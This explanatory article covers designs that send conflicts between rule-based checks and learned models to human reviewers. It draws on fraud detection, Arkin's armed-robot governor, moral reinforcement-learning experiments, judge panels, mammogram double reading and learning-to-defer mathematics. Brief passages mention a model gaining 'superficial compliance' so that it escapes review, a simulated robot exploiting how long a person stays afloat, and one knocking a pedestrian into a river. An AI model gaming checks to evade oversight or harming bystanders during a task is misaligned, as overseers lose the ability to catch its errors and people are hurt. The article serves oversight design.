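# Escalating conflicts between rules and learned judgment to human reviewers

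## Rules, learned judgment and the human reviewer

Automated systems often have to decide whether an action is acceptable before they carry it out, such as approving a payment, publishing a post, releasing a dose of a drug or overtaking a cyclist. Engineers have two established ways to build this check. They can write rules for software to apply, or they can train a model on many past cases labelled with the right answer, so that it learns to estimate the answer for a new case. Some systems use both. When the two checks give opposite answers, the system can escalate the case, which means handing it to a person to decide.

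*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gives an example from card payments. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he neared the Pacific coast, where a petrol pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged the account because it rated a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no trail of purchases leading there, as suspicious. Allen rang the number on the back of the card and explained, and the agent removed the flag.

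Suppose a company of this kind runs two checks on every purchase. Its *constraint module* applies explicit rules and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". One rule might forbid any purchase more than 1,000 miles from the customer's home unless the customer has bought something along the way. Its *learned judgment* is a model, trained on past purchases that were mostly honest but sometimes fraudulent, that estimates whether a new purchase is acceptable. Anyone at the company can read the distance rule, predict what it will do and change it overnight, but the rule cannot distinguish a theft from a road trip on which the customer bought nothing. The model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, such as a tiny test purchase shortly before a large one, but it is hard to inspect, and its estimates are least reliable for purchases unlike those it was trained on. The usual reason for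 having both checks is that each is strong roughly where the other is weak.

### The four verdict pairs

Two checks with two possible verdicts each give four combinations.

| Constraint module | Learned judgment | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Permitted | Weekly groceries near home | The purchase goes through |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Five televisions, 2,000 miles from home, minutes after a test purchase | The company stops the purchase |
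| Forbidden | Permitted | Petrol 2,000 miles from home, for a customer who makes the same drive every summer | Conflict |
| Permitted | Forbidden | A long run of gift cards from the shop round the corner | Conflict |

The two kinds of conflict carry different risks. When only the rule forbids a purchase, the likely mistake is to turn away an honest customer because the rule is too broad, but allowing the purchase means setting aside a written rule. When only the learned judgment forbids it, the likely mistake is to allow a harm that no rule anticipated, but blocking the purchase means acting on a reason that nobody can point to in writing. Both checks can also permit a fraud, in which case no conflict arises and no person reviews the case.

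A designer can settle a mixed pair in four ways:

- The rule prevails, so the company refuses the petrol and sells the gift cards.
- The learned judgment prevails, so the petrol goes through and the gift cards do not.
- The system blends the two, for example by letting distance from home add points to a single fraud score.
- The system holds the purchase and asks a person.

If the same check prevails in both mixed pairs, the other check has no effect on any outcome, and the company could switch it off. A designer who wants both checks to matter, without blending them or asking a person to decide, has to let a different check prevail in each pair. The most common way to do this is to stop a purchase whenever either check forbids it. This policy catches the most fraud but also turns away the most honest customers.

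### Early hybrid designs

The idea of combining rules with learning comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, credits that article with the first high-level classification of the field. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) defines a top-down design as one in which an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, determines how the whole system evaluates an action. It defines a bottom-up design as one in which the system explores courses of action and receives rewards for praiseworthy ones.

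Wallach found problems with both top-down and bottom-up approaches. Top-down designers must weigh values against each other, resolve conflicts between rules and make sure the system has enough information to apply them. Bottom-up learning is slow, and it is unclear what goal an evolving system should have. The constraint module comes from the top-down tradition, while learned judgment comes from the bottom-up one.

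Some hybrids combine rules and learning without producing two verdicts that can disagree. Wallach and Allen's chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) looked to Aristotle's virtues, which people can describe explicitly but seem to acquire through a bottom-up process. Song and Yeung (2022), in *A pluralist hybrid model for moral AIs*, propose a system in which machine learning estimates the variables in explicit moral rules, and the rules determine the decision. They argue that this makes decisions less opaque than learning alone would. But with only one verdict, nothing contradicts a bad estimate, whereas disagreement between separate verdicts would reveal some mistakes.

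Hybrids of rules and learning were slow to spread. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, found that popular techniques used either fully hard-coded rules or behaviour learnt without any direct statement of moral principles. The paper, also titled *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, reviews some exceptions, including safety-shielded reinforcement learning and Constitutional AI. The first uses a layer of rules to block forbidden moves by a system that learns by trial and error. The second uses a written list of principles to steer the training of a language model. Neither technique needs a person to decide disputed cases while the system runs.

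Ronald Arkin's designs for armed robots, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, do involve a person. A component Arkin named the ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It applies prohibitions, which encode the Laws of War, and obligations, which come from the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. One test scenario reconstructs an incident the Associated Press reported in 2006, in which enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The robot is obliged to engage them, but the Laws of War prohibit attacks on cultural property, so the governor blocks the shot.

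Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a responsibility advisor, the part of the system that deals with the human operator. Before a mission, the operator must accept each obligation individually and type their name to take responsibility. During the mission, the operator may override the governor's setting to allow or prevent firing. To lift a prohibition, the operator must read an explanation of each violated constraint and tick it off, and two people must enter coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system then automatically notifies higher authorities. A single operator can stop the robot from firing immediately, with no explanation first.

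The operator provides the second opinion in this scheme because it has no learned judgment. Arkin and colleagues kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components, allowing only an adaptor that changes the explicit constraints between missions in a form the operator can inspect. Their evidence is also limited. An experimenter played a naive user, logged on for two missions and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. This showed that the interface displays the constraints, but it could not show whether operators make better decisions after reading them.

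### The case for asking a person

One argument for escalation concerns legitimacy. Setting a rule aside is an exercise of authority, and Arkin and colleagues hold that authority over a fundamental legal limit belongs to a human commander or statesman and never to the robot. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues report a broader version of this view, that a machine should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on the most ethical course, which some authors hold. They also report two replies. Declining to act is itself a moral choice, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates, and a machine that is not allowed to act provides none of its benefits, such as avoiding traffic accidents in the case of autonomous cars. These replies apply more strongly to a machine that simply stops than to one that asks a human, provided that somebody answers in time.

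A more practical argument for human review is that a reviewer can learn context the system lacks. Allen could tell the agent on the telephone about his drive, which had left no trace in the card company's records. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, makes a general criticism of rules using the example of MedEthEx, a program that applied four principles of medical ethics. Its recommendations were easy to trace back to their reasons, but Brophy argues that rigid systems of this type cope badly with edge cases and human nuance. How much a reviewer adds depends on what the reviewer can find out, for example by telephoning the customer. A reviewer who sees only the record that the model has already processed can add only a different reading of it.

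Allen and colleagues (2006) used the term "bounded morality" to mean that a rule-following machine behaves inoffensively only in situations that its designers predicted. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit with a framework for automated vehicles. Developers specify in advance when a vehicle may resolve a conflict between values by itself and when it must pass control to someone else, including in situations that nobody foresaw. The framework separates *delegation*, which gives a human driver or an oversight body responsibility for resolving the conflict, from *transfer*, the operational handover of control. Unlike a card company, which can delegate by phone, a car at speed needs a driver who is ready to take the wheel.

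Brophy objects to putting a rule system in charge of a large language model, arguing that this may lead to "irresolvable conflicts or superficial compliance". Escalation partly addresses the conflicts, because someone outside the system can settle them. It does little about superficial compliance, because a model that has learnt to look acceptable under the rules produces verdicts that match theirs, so its cases are not sent to a reviewer.

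### The case against, and how to measure it

The objections to asking a human reviewer are cost, delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. Four measures help to weigh these objections. To define the measures, suppose that 5 of 100 card purchases are fraudulent.

- *Prevalence* is the share of cases in the stream that the company really ought to stop, here 5%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of those cases that a check does stop. If the company's check raises an alert on 4 of the 5 frauds, its detection rate is 80%.
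- A *false alarm* is an alert on a case that should have gone through. If the check also flags 19 of the 95 honest purchases, its false alarm rate is 20%.
- The *share of alerts that are justified* is 4 out of 23, or about 17%.

For prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are justified is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on prevalence. If half the purchases are fraudulent, the same check flags 40 frauds and 10 honest purchases, so 80% of its alerts are justified, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same as before. A check can therefore catch most frauds while most of its alerts are wrong, and this is normal when the thing it is meant to stop is rare.

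If an agent spends three minutes on each alert, the 23 alerts take 69 minutes, or about 17 minutes for each fraud among them. Learning-to-defer techniques train a model to choose whether to decide each case itself or pass it to a person.

Delay harms the customer rather than the company. Allen lost only the time it took to try a second petrol station and make a call, but he and his co-authors ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

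Reviewers have a detection rate too. Suppose that after a morning of false alarms, the agent approves 2 of the 4 flagged frauds and all 19 honest purchases. The agent's detection rate is 50%, and the system and agent together stop 2 of the original 5 frauds, or 40%. Blocking every alert automatically would have stopped 4 frauds but turned away 19 honest customers. Having a person review alerts cannot stop more frauds than automatic blocking, so the benefit has to come from the honest purchases the reviewer approves. If the person instead reviews cases the system would have let through, they can stop additional frauds but may also refuse some honest customers.

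Wallach gives a reason to expect errors of deference. He reports a concern that people who use medical decision aids may abandon responsibility and rely on the machine's advice, and that doctors may be uneasy about ignoring it when lawyers can obtain the computerised audit trail. Such reviewers also risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Both problems weaken the argument from legitimacy, which assumes that the person with the authority to decide actually decides.

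### Rules that a reviewer may waive

Asking a person makes sense only if that person has the power to change the outcome, and for some rules nobody in the organisation should have that power. A card company might authorise any trained agent to set aside the distance rule after confirming the caller's identity, which makes the rule *waivable*. A rule against sending money to someone on a government sanctions list would be *unwaivable*, because the company would let no employee set it aside.

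Allen and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2006 between hard constraints, which a machine may never violate, and soft constraints, which it may relax to pursue other goals. Philosophers likewise distinguish absolute duties from prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them. A waivable rule is stricter than a soft constraint in that the machine may not relax it on its own.

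Even a rule that no one may waive can produce cases for a reviewer. For example, a customer may only share a name with someone on the sanctions list. An agent who establishes this has not waived the rule but found, as a matter of fact, that it does not apply. A procedure that doesn't separate whether a rule applies from whether to waive it will either prevent reviewers from correcting plain errors or let them make exceptions in the name of correcting errors.

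Arkin and colleagues were torn over whether humans should be able to override their prohibitions. Their design includes an override procedure requiring two authorisations because they follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows that a statesman may override the Laws of War in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and must then bear the guilt. Yet they do not generally recommend using the procedure and suggest that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system can err only on the side of not firing. Base rates support their caution. If situations that justify breaking the rule are very rare, even careful officers will mistake some ordinary emergencies for catastrophes, and most of the waivers they grant may be wrong. The argument is weaker where good exceptions are common and a wrong waiver does little damage, as with the distance rule.

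A reviewer needs to waive a prohibition only when the constraint module forbids an action that the learned judgment permits. When the module permits an action and the learned judgment forbids it, a reviewer who stops the action overrides no prohibition, so a junior agent can safely have that power. Stopping the action may still neglect a duty to act, which is why Arkin's advisor shows an operator who halts the robot the obligations that the halt leaves unmet.

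## Detecting when the rules and the learned judgment conflict

The simplest way to detect a conflict is to check whether the rules and the learned judgment reach opposite verdicts. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores how close the learned judgment was to the opposite verdict. A learned judgment usually produces a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. With a threshold of 0.50, it permits both a purchase of several gift cards that scores 0.48 and a bag of groceries that scores 0.02. Designers can therefore add a test that escalates any case whose score is close to the threshold, even when the rules and the learned judgment agree.

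A score near the threshold is a useful signal only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, measured this for a Korean language model that handles requests under a company's written policy. For each request, the model picks one of seven actions, including answering, using a software tool, escalating to a person and refusing. Without step-by-step reasoning, it chose correctly about 94% of the time on the kinds of policy in its training data and 70.7% of the time on 300 test cases with unfamiliar policies. Reasoning first raised its accuracy on the unfamiliar policies to 88.0%. When the model reasoned only on the cases where its confidence was low, it reasoned on half of them and reached 85.7%. Han and colleagues call this reduction in reasoning modest, because the model often gave high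 confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar policies. If human reviewers handled the low-confidence cases instead, they would receive half of the cases and still never see those confident mistakes.

### Rules that no single action can satisfy

Rules can also conflict with one another before any learned judgment is involved. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University, 2025), gives a precise test for such conflicts. In the thesis, a simulated robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The robot is obliged not to push anyone off the bridge and to rescue anyone in the water.

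The test translates each obligation into the set of next moves that comply with it. Write *T*(*φ*, *s*) for the moves that comply with obligation *φ* in situation *s*. Two obligations *φ* and *ψ* clash in *s* when

*T*(*φ*, *s*) ∩ *T*(*ψ*, *s*) = ∅,

that is, when no move appears in both sets. Two trained components supply the sets. For an obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network picks the single best move, so the set has one member. For an obligation to avoid something, a safety filter removes the risky moves and the set contains all the others. Suppose the robot stands next to a pedestrian on the bridge while someone is drowning below. Its six moves are left, right, up, down, pull out and wait. The rescue requires "down", which would knock the pedestrian into the river, and the filter allows everything except "down". The sets have no move in common, so the obligations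 clash.

If the robot has already learned which obligation ranks higher, it follows that one. Otherwise it picks one at random, because Dargasz wants to avoid the paralysis of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. When the robot has broken an obligation, what she calls a moral judge returns the obligation it should have met and the fact that gave rise to it. The robot adds that rule if it was missing and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on. From then on, it resolves every conflict with the same relevant facts in the same way.

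Dargasz argues that people could easily act as the judge because giving reasons as feedback comes naturally to them, and she suggests involving ethicists. But in her experiments the judge was a software module with a fixed ranking of obligations that put rescue first. After 100 rounds of its feedback, the robot had learned that ranking, which shows that the update works when the judge is perfectly consistent. She did not test what happens when two human judges rank the obligations differently.

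The design detects the clash before the robot moves but consults the judge only after it has moved. If the robot asked a person instead of picking at random, the design would become an escalation procedure. The robot would ask only about pairs of obligations that it had not yet ranked, so it would ask less often as it learned. The drawback is that one answer would govern many later cases. Dargasz points out that her robot keeps putting rescue first even in a simulation where the drowning person usually dies before the robot arrives.

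The test can also report a conflict that waiting would resolve. Dargasz compared her robot with one trained on a combined reward for delivery, rescue and not pushing. The second robot waited for the pedestrian to leave the bridge and then rescued the swimmer in time. The reason-based robot also rescued everyone, but it consistently knocked the pedestrian into the water on the way. Dargasz defends her robot's behaviour by arguing that the second robot had exploited how long a person stayed afloat in the simulation, which a robot in the real world could not know. That is a fair point about training. But a report that no action satisfies both rules may mean only that no immediate action does, so a reviewer should be able to answer "wait".

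### Judges that disagree

Some designers replace the single learned judgment with a panel of language models and treat disagreement among them as a reason to call a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that the number of dissenting votes is too crude a signal and that the panel's stated reasons should also count. They created five judges from one language model, instructing them to focus respectively on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each judge decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

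Wawer and Chudziak counted the judges as agreeing when at least four of the five reached the same decision. To compare the judges' reasoning, they converted each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the similarity of the ten possible pairs. They counted an average of 0.72 or more as similar reasoning, a cut-off they chose using a separate set of 200 comments. They then used the two measures to sort 1,000 test comments from a public collection on hate speech into four groups. Each comment also had a score from 0 to 1 for how much its human annotators had disagreed.

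| Decisions | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Human annotators disagreed most about the last group, where the judges identified the same things but reached opposite conclusions. One such comment complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The judges that focused on harm and community norms concluded that it should be removed, while those that focused on free expression and the law concluded that it should stay. Wawer and Chudziak propose sending such cases to people because they think a better model would not resolve them.

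The four-group method is moderately better than counting votes. Given one comment from the most disputed quarter and one from the rest, it ranked the disputed one higher 72% of the time, against 66% for a measure based on votes alone. Its advantage over simply measuring how much the justifications differed disappeared when all five judges received identical instructions. Wawer and Chudziak consider cases with the same decision and similar reasons suitable for automatic handling, yet human annotators disagreed about these cases much more than about those with the same decision and different reasons (first row of the table). Only 41 comments were in the similar-reasons group, so the figure is uncertain, but it does not support trusting unanimous judges most when their reasons are similar.

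Vote-based escalation would also have sent 762 of the 1,000 comments to a person. A platform should not expect that rate, because the sample does not represent a normal day's traffic, but the figure shows that a panel built to represent different viewpoints splits readily. The study does not measure whether escalation improves decisions, because its target was disagreement among annotators, which can come from unclear wording or carelessness as well as from competing values.

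Judges built on different models might share fewer blind spots but disagree even more often. Han and colleagues had two commercial models from different companies label policy cases independently. The models' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.47 on one set of cases and 0.40 on another. Neither run was complete, and Han and colleagues abandoned the approach.

### Conflicts that no reviewer could resolve

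Han and colleagues instead wrote the correct answers into a small program, which they call an executor. It takes the facts of a request and checks a list of rules in a fixed order until one applies. The first rule refuses any request that the policy prohibits and that no human approval could make acceptable. The second escalates any request that only an authorised person could permit, or that the policy reserves for human review. If neither applies, the remaining options are asking the customer for missing information, asking for confirmation, using a tool or simply answering.

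With this order, reviewers do not see conflicts over rules that cannot be waived, such as the ban on payments to people on a sanctions list. The executor would also refuse a customer who merely shares a listed person's name, unless its designers added a separate fact for uncertain matches.

An executor is only as reliable as the facts it receives. Han and colleagues generated the facts first and then had other models turn them into realistic requests, but a deployed system has to extract the facts from a customer's message. Language models also had difficulty deciding whether to refuse or escalate. On 45 cases that tested this distinction, models that answered without reasoning and had no special training on it chose correctly about 67% to 71% of the time.

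### What "zero false escalations" leaves out

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) report a much cleaner result in *Think Before You Act*. They put an organisation's rules into the instructions of language-model agents that run a supermarket supply chain. Each agent had to reason through the rules before acting, then proceed, correct its plan or escalate to a manager. Across four scenarios, with ten differently worded runs of each, all 19 escalations were correct. Bandara and colleagues call this "zero false escalations" and conclude that managers hear only about cases that warrant their attention.

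The figure does not account for cases that should have reached a manager and did not. Two of the four scenarios called for escalation, for a total of 20 runs, and the agent escalated in 19 of them. In the other run, it was handling a $45,000 purchase order, well above the $10,000 limit for orders without human approval. According to Bandara and colleagues, the request was ambiguously worded, and the agent found the right rules but reasoned from them to the wrong conclusion.

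The test also does not establish that false escalations are rare. Only 20 runs gave the agents a chance to escalate wrongly, and they covered two situations, a routine data request and an unverified supplier. A system that wrongly escalated 5% of harmless cases would still make no false escalations in 20 independent runs about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Half of the test runs deserved escalation. If only 1 case in 100 did, a false escalation rate of 1% would mean that about half of the escalations to the manager were unnecessary.

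### Ten thousand cases

The same arithmetic applies to conflicts between two checks. Suppose a system considers 10,000 actions and should stop 100 of them, a prevalence of 1%. The constraint module catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly forbids 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions. The learned judgment catches 90 and wrongly forbids 3% of the harmless ones. Both would be good checks by most standards.

Suppose also that the rules and the judgment make errors independently, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The rules miss 20% of bad actions and the judgment misses 10%, so both miss 20% × 10% = 2%, or 2 actions. The rules alone catch 80% × 10% = 8%, and the judgment alone catches 20% × 90% = 18%. Among the harmless actions, the rules wrongly forbid 495 and the judgment wrongly forbids 297. By the same calculation, both forbid about 15 of these, which leaves 480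 that only the rules forbid and 282 that only the judgment forbids.

| Rules | Judgment | Harmless actions | Bad actions, independent errors | Bad actions, 8 missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | 9,123 | 2 | 8 |
| Forbid | Permit | 480 | 8 | 2 |
| Permit | Forbid | 282 | 18 | 12 |
| Forbid | Forbid | 15 | 72 | 78 |

The two middle rows are the conflicts. If errors are independent, there are about 788 conflicts, and in 26 of them (3.3%) the system ought to stop the action. A reviewer would see about 29 harmless cases for every bad one, and people are more likely to overlook rarer targets. The system ought to stop 6% of the actions that only the judgment forbids, compared with 1.6% of those that only the rules forbid. These percentages depend on the assumed error rates, but a designer with real error rates can do the same calculation for each kind of conflict.

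A perfect reviewer of the conflicts would stop all 26 bad actions and release the 762 harmless ones. Including the 72 bad actions that both checks forbid, the system would stop 98 out of 100. Blocking every action that either check forbids would also stop 98 bad actions, without a reviewer, but it would block 777 harmless actions instead of 15.

### Errors that both checks share

The rules and the learned judgment probably don't fail independently. Both usually use the same record, so a wrong entry affects both. If engineers train the judgment on past cases in which the rules decided what to block, the model may have the same gaps as the rules. Both may also fail on new kinds of cases. Neither can detect a thief who buys ordinary groceries near the victim's home, because nothing about the purchase looks unusual.

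The last column of the table keeps both detection rates the same but supposes that 8 of the bad actions escape both checks instead of 2. In general, if the rules miss *a* bad actions, the judgment misses *b* and both miss *m*, the number of bad actions among the conflicts is

*a* + *b* − 2*m*.

If one check misses *a* = 20 bad actions and the other misses *b* = 10, the number of bad actions sent to reviewers falls from 26 to 14 as the number missed by both, *m*, rises from 2 to 8. Each additional shared miss removes two bad actions from review, because one more gets past both checks and one more is caught by both. About 776 conflicts remain, so the reviewers do nearly the same amount of work, but only 1.8% of the conflicts involve bad actions, down from 3.3%. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the 8 bad actions that both checks miss get through.

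The reviewers' results would not show that the checks share blind spots, and the obvious statistical remedy makes the problem worse because it assumes that their errors are independent. Under that assumption, the number of bad actions that both checks miss equals the number that only the rules catch, times the number that only the judgment catches, divided by the number that both catch. In the independent case this gives 8 × 18 / 72 = 2, the correct number. In the shared case it gives 2 × 12 / 78, or about 0.3, when the true number is 8. As the checks share more blind spots, the estimate falls while the true number rises. Fewer conflicts over bad actions can therefore mean that both checks have improved or that both fail on the same cases.

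Checks can share false alarms too. If all 297 harmless actions that the judgment forbids were among the 495 that the rules forbid, the harmless conflicts would drop from 762 to 198. Reviewers would have fewer conflicts to review, and a larger share of them would involve harmful actions, but the system would automatically block 297 harmless actions without review.

The direct way to find bad actions that both checks miss is to send reviewers a random sample of the actions both permit. The sample has to be large, because with 8 bad actions among about 9,131, a sample of 500 has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any of them.

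### Two readers of the same mammogram

Breast screening has long used a similar arrangement, with two people in place of the two checks. In the British screening programme, two readers examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. When they disagree, a third reader or a meeting usually settles the case, a step known as arbitration. Robinson and Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed two years of such cases at one unit in Northern Ireland. The unit took 815 disputed mammograms to consensus meetings and recalled 312 of the women, of whom 40 had cancer.

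So about 4.9% of the disagreements involved a cancer, close to the 3.3% in the invented example, although the unit's real error rates were surely different. The meetings also spared 503 women a recall. The abstract does not report how many of them later developed cancer, so the disagreements included at least 40 cancers.

Smith and colleagues, at the same conference, reported on a Birmingham screening service that ran an artificial intelligence program silently alongside its human readers for eight months. The results cover every group in the table except the cases that both the program and the readers passed.

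- Both the readers and the program flagged 146 women, and 58 of them (40%) had cancer.
- The readers alone flagged 270, and 20 of them (7%) had cancer.
- In another 604 cases, apparently those that only the program flagged, the service recalled 6 women and found 2 cancers.

As in the example, agreement to recall was strong evidence of cancer, and disagreement was weak evidence. But the program would have missed 20 of the 78 cancers that the readers found if it had been the only reader, which is why disagreements are worth reviewing.

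The number of disagreements depends on the readers as much as on the images. Sewell and colleagues compared two years at a Scottish centre that double-reads mammograms from women with symptoms. In the first year, an experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms. In the second, a less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738. The disagreement rate more than tripled, but arbitration found 4 cancers in the first year and 3 in the second. A rise in conflicts in an automated system may likewise mean that one of its checks has got worse, and is weak evidence by itself that the system's actions have become more dangerous.

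Some screening units have also started to review cases where both readers agree. In Gateshead, Morrell and colleagues extended arbitration to women whom both readers wanted to recall. The recall rate at first screens fell from 7.1% to 4.6%, and the cancer detection rate did not drop. The unit adopted a lower recall target at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the change came from arbitration.

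That second look catches shared false alarms but not shared misses, because none of these units arbitrated mammograms that both readers had passed. A missed cancer comes to light only later, often when the woman notices symptoms before her next three-yearly screen. Screening units count these as interval cancers, and Robinson and Johnston report that their unit's rate stayed within national standards. The nearest equivalent for a card company is a customer disputing a payment that both checks had let through.

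## Deciding which conflicts are worth a person's time

The two checks in the invented system conflict on about 788 of every 10,000 actions, and the system should stop only 26 of those. Stopping the 26 may not justify the effort of reviewing all 788, so the designer needs a way to choose which conflicts to escalate. Machine-learning researchers have long studied the closely related choice of when a classifier should answer and when it should leave the case to somebody else.

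### The reject option

The oldest method lets a classifier abstain. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs a fixed amount *c*, and the classifier's most likely answer has probability *q* of being right. Answering then costs 1 − *q* on average, so the classifier should abstain when

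*q* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.1, the classifier answers only when *q* is at least 90%. The gift-card purchase that scored 0.48 for fraud has a 52% chance of being honest, so it goes to a person. The groceries that scored 0.02 go through.

The rule is simple because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and applies the same penalty to every abstention, no matter how likely the reviewer is to get the case wrong. Neither simplification suits a company that relies on fallible reviewers to find rare frauds.

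### The break-even point

Suppose a missed bad action costs 100 and a review costs 1, in whatever unit the company uses. Suppose also that an action goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. If an action has probability *p* of being bad and the reviewer has detection rate *d*, a review prevents an expected loss of 100*pd*. In general, with a review cost *k* and a harm cost *H*, a review is worth its price when

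*p* > *k* / (*dH*).

The break-even point is 1% for a perfect reviewer (Chow's rule with *c* = 0.01), 1.25% for a reviewer who catches 80% of bad actions, and 7% for one who catches one in seven.

In the running example, the system ought to stop 1.6% of the actions that only the rule forbids and 6.0% of those that only the learned judgment forbids. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad actions is worth asking about both kinds of conflict. Reviewing the 300 judgment-only conflicts stops about 14 bad actions and saves 1,140 after review costs, while reviewing the 488 rule-only conflicts stops about 6 and saves 152. A reviewer who catches only one in seven bad actions isn't worth asking about either kind.

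The case for reviewing rule-only conflicts is also fragile. In the version of the example where the two checks share more blind spots and 8 bad actions escape both, only 2 of 482 rule-only conflicts (0.4%) are bad. That is well below the break-even point, while the judgment-only conflicts stay above it at 4.1%. The result also depends on how much a missed bad action costs relative to a review. With the original figures and the 80% reviewer, judgment-only conflicts are worth reviewing if that ratio is at least 21, and rule-only conflicts only if it is at least 76. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 50 or 500 can therefore still agree to review the judgment-only conflicts.

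The analysis so far assumes that unreviewed actions go ahead. A system can also block them, which causes a loss when the action is harmless. The next table gives the average loss per conflict if blocking a harmless action counts as a loss of 5 and reviewers release every harmless action they see.

| Conflict | Let through | Block | Ask a reviewer who catches 80% | Ask a reviewer who catches one in seven |
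|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule forbids | 1.64 | 4.92 | 1.33 | 2.41 |
| Only the learned judgment forbids | 6.00 | 4.70 | 2.20 | 6.14 |

Sending conflicts to the good reviewer is cheapest in both rows. If only the weak reviewer is available, the cheapest policy is to let the rule-only conflicts through and block the judgment-only ones without review.

But if a company does not want its software to set aside a written rule, the only choices in the first row are to block the action or ask a reviewer. Asking the weak reviewer then looks worthwhile, at a cost of 2.41 per conflict against 4.92 for blocking. Nearly all of that saving comes from releasing harmless actions. A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would also beat blocking, at 2.64. A cost calculation can therefore appear to justify rubber-stamping when the real problem is that the rule forbids too much, and the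 company would do better to narrow it.

### Learning to defer

The break-even calculation uses one average for each kind of conflict, although some rule-only conflicts are much riskier than others and reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer estimates both things case by case. Mozannar and Sontag start from a loss that scores the model and the reviewer as one system:

*L* = average of [*h* ≠ *y*] × [case kept] + [*v* ≠ *y*] × [case passed on].

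Here *y* is the correct answer, *h* is the model's answer and *v* is the reviewer's. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the model keeps six cases and gets one wrong, and the reviewer decides four and gets one wrong, the loss is 2 out of 10. The loss doesn't include the model's errors on cases it passes to the reviewer or the reviewer's likely errors on cases the model keeps.

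The best policy under this loss is to pass a case on when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's top answer. This can lead to very different decisions from Chow's rule. For example, a model whose top answer has only a 60% chance of being right should still keep the case if the reviewer gets such cases right half the time. A designer can add a penalty for each review so that the model keeps more cases.

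Engineers can't train a model on this loss directly. Training usually makes small changes to the model's internal weights in whichever direction reduces the loss. Here, a small change usually alters no verdict, so the loss stays flat and gives no direction, then jumps when a verdict flips. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the training method isn't the only source of difficulty. It considered very simple models, in which one straight boundary separates the two verdicts and another separates kept cases from deferred ones. Even when some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does much better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

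The usual way round the problem is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers, so a model that used to choose between "permit" and "forbid" now spreads a total probability of 1 over three options. For each training case, the loss is

−log *Q*(correct answer) − [reviewer was right] × log *Q*(defer),

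where *Q* is the probability the model gives to an option. The first term is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it shrinks as the model puts more probability on the correct answer. The second term rewards probability on "defer", but only for cases that the reviewer got right. When the reviewer got a case wrong, the term vanishes and the model has only the correct answer to learn.

With enough training and data, a sufficiently flexible model's output for each label approaches that label's true probability divided by 1 plus the reviewer's chance of being right. Its output for "defer" approaches the reviewer's chance of being right divided by the same sum. Suppose that for some purchase, "permit" is correct with probability 0.7, "forbid" with probability 0.3, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. The outputs are then 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "permit", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for "forbid"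 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" is highest, so the model sends the purchase to the reviewer, as the original loss requires. Mozannar and Sontag also add a weight to the first term for cases the reviewer got right. Lowering this weight focuses training on the cases the reviewer gets wrong.

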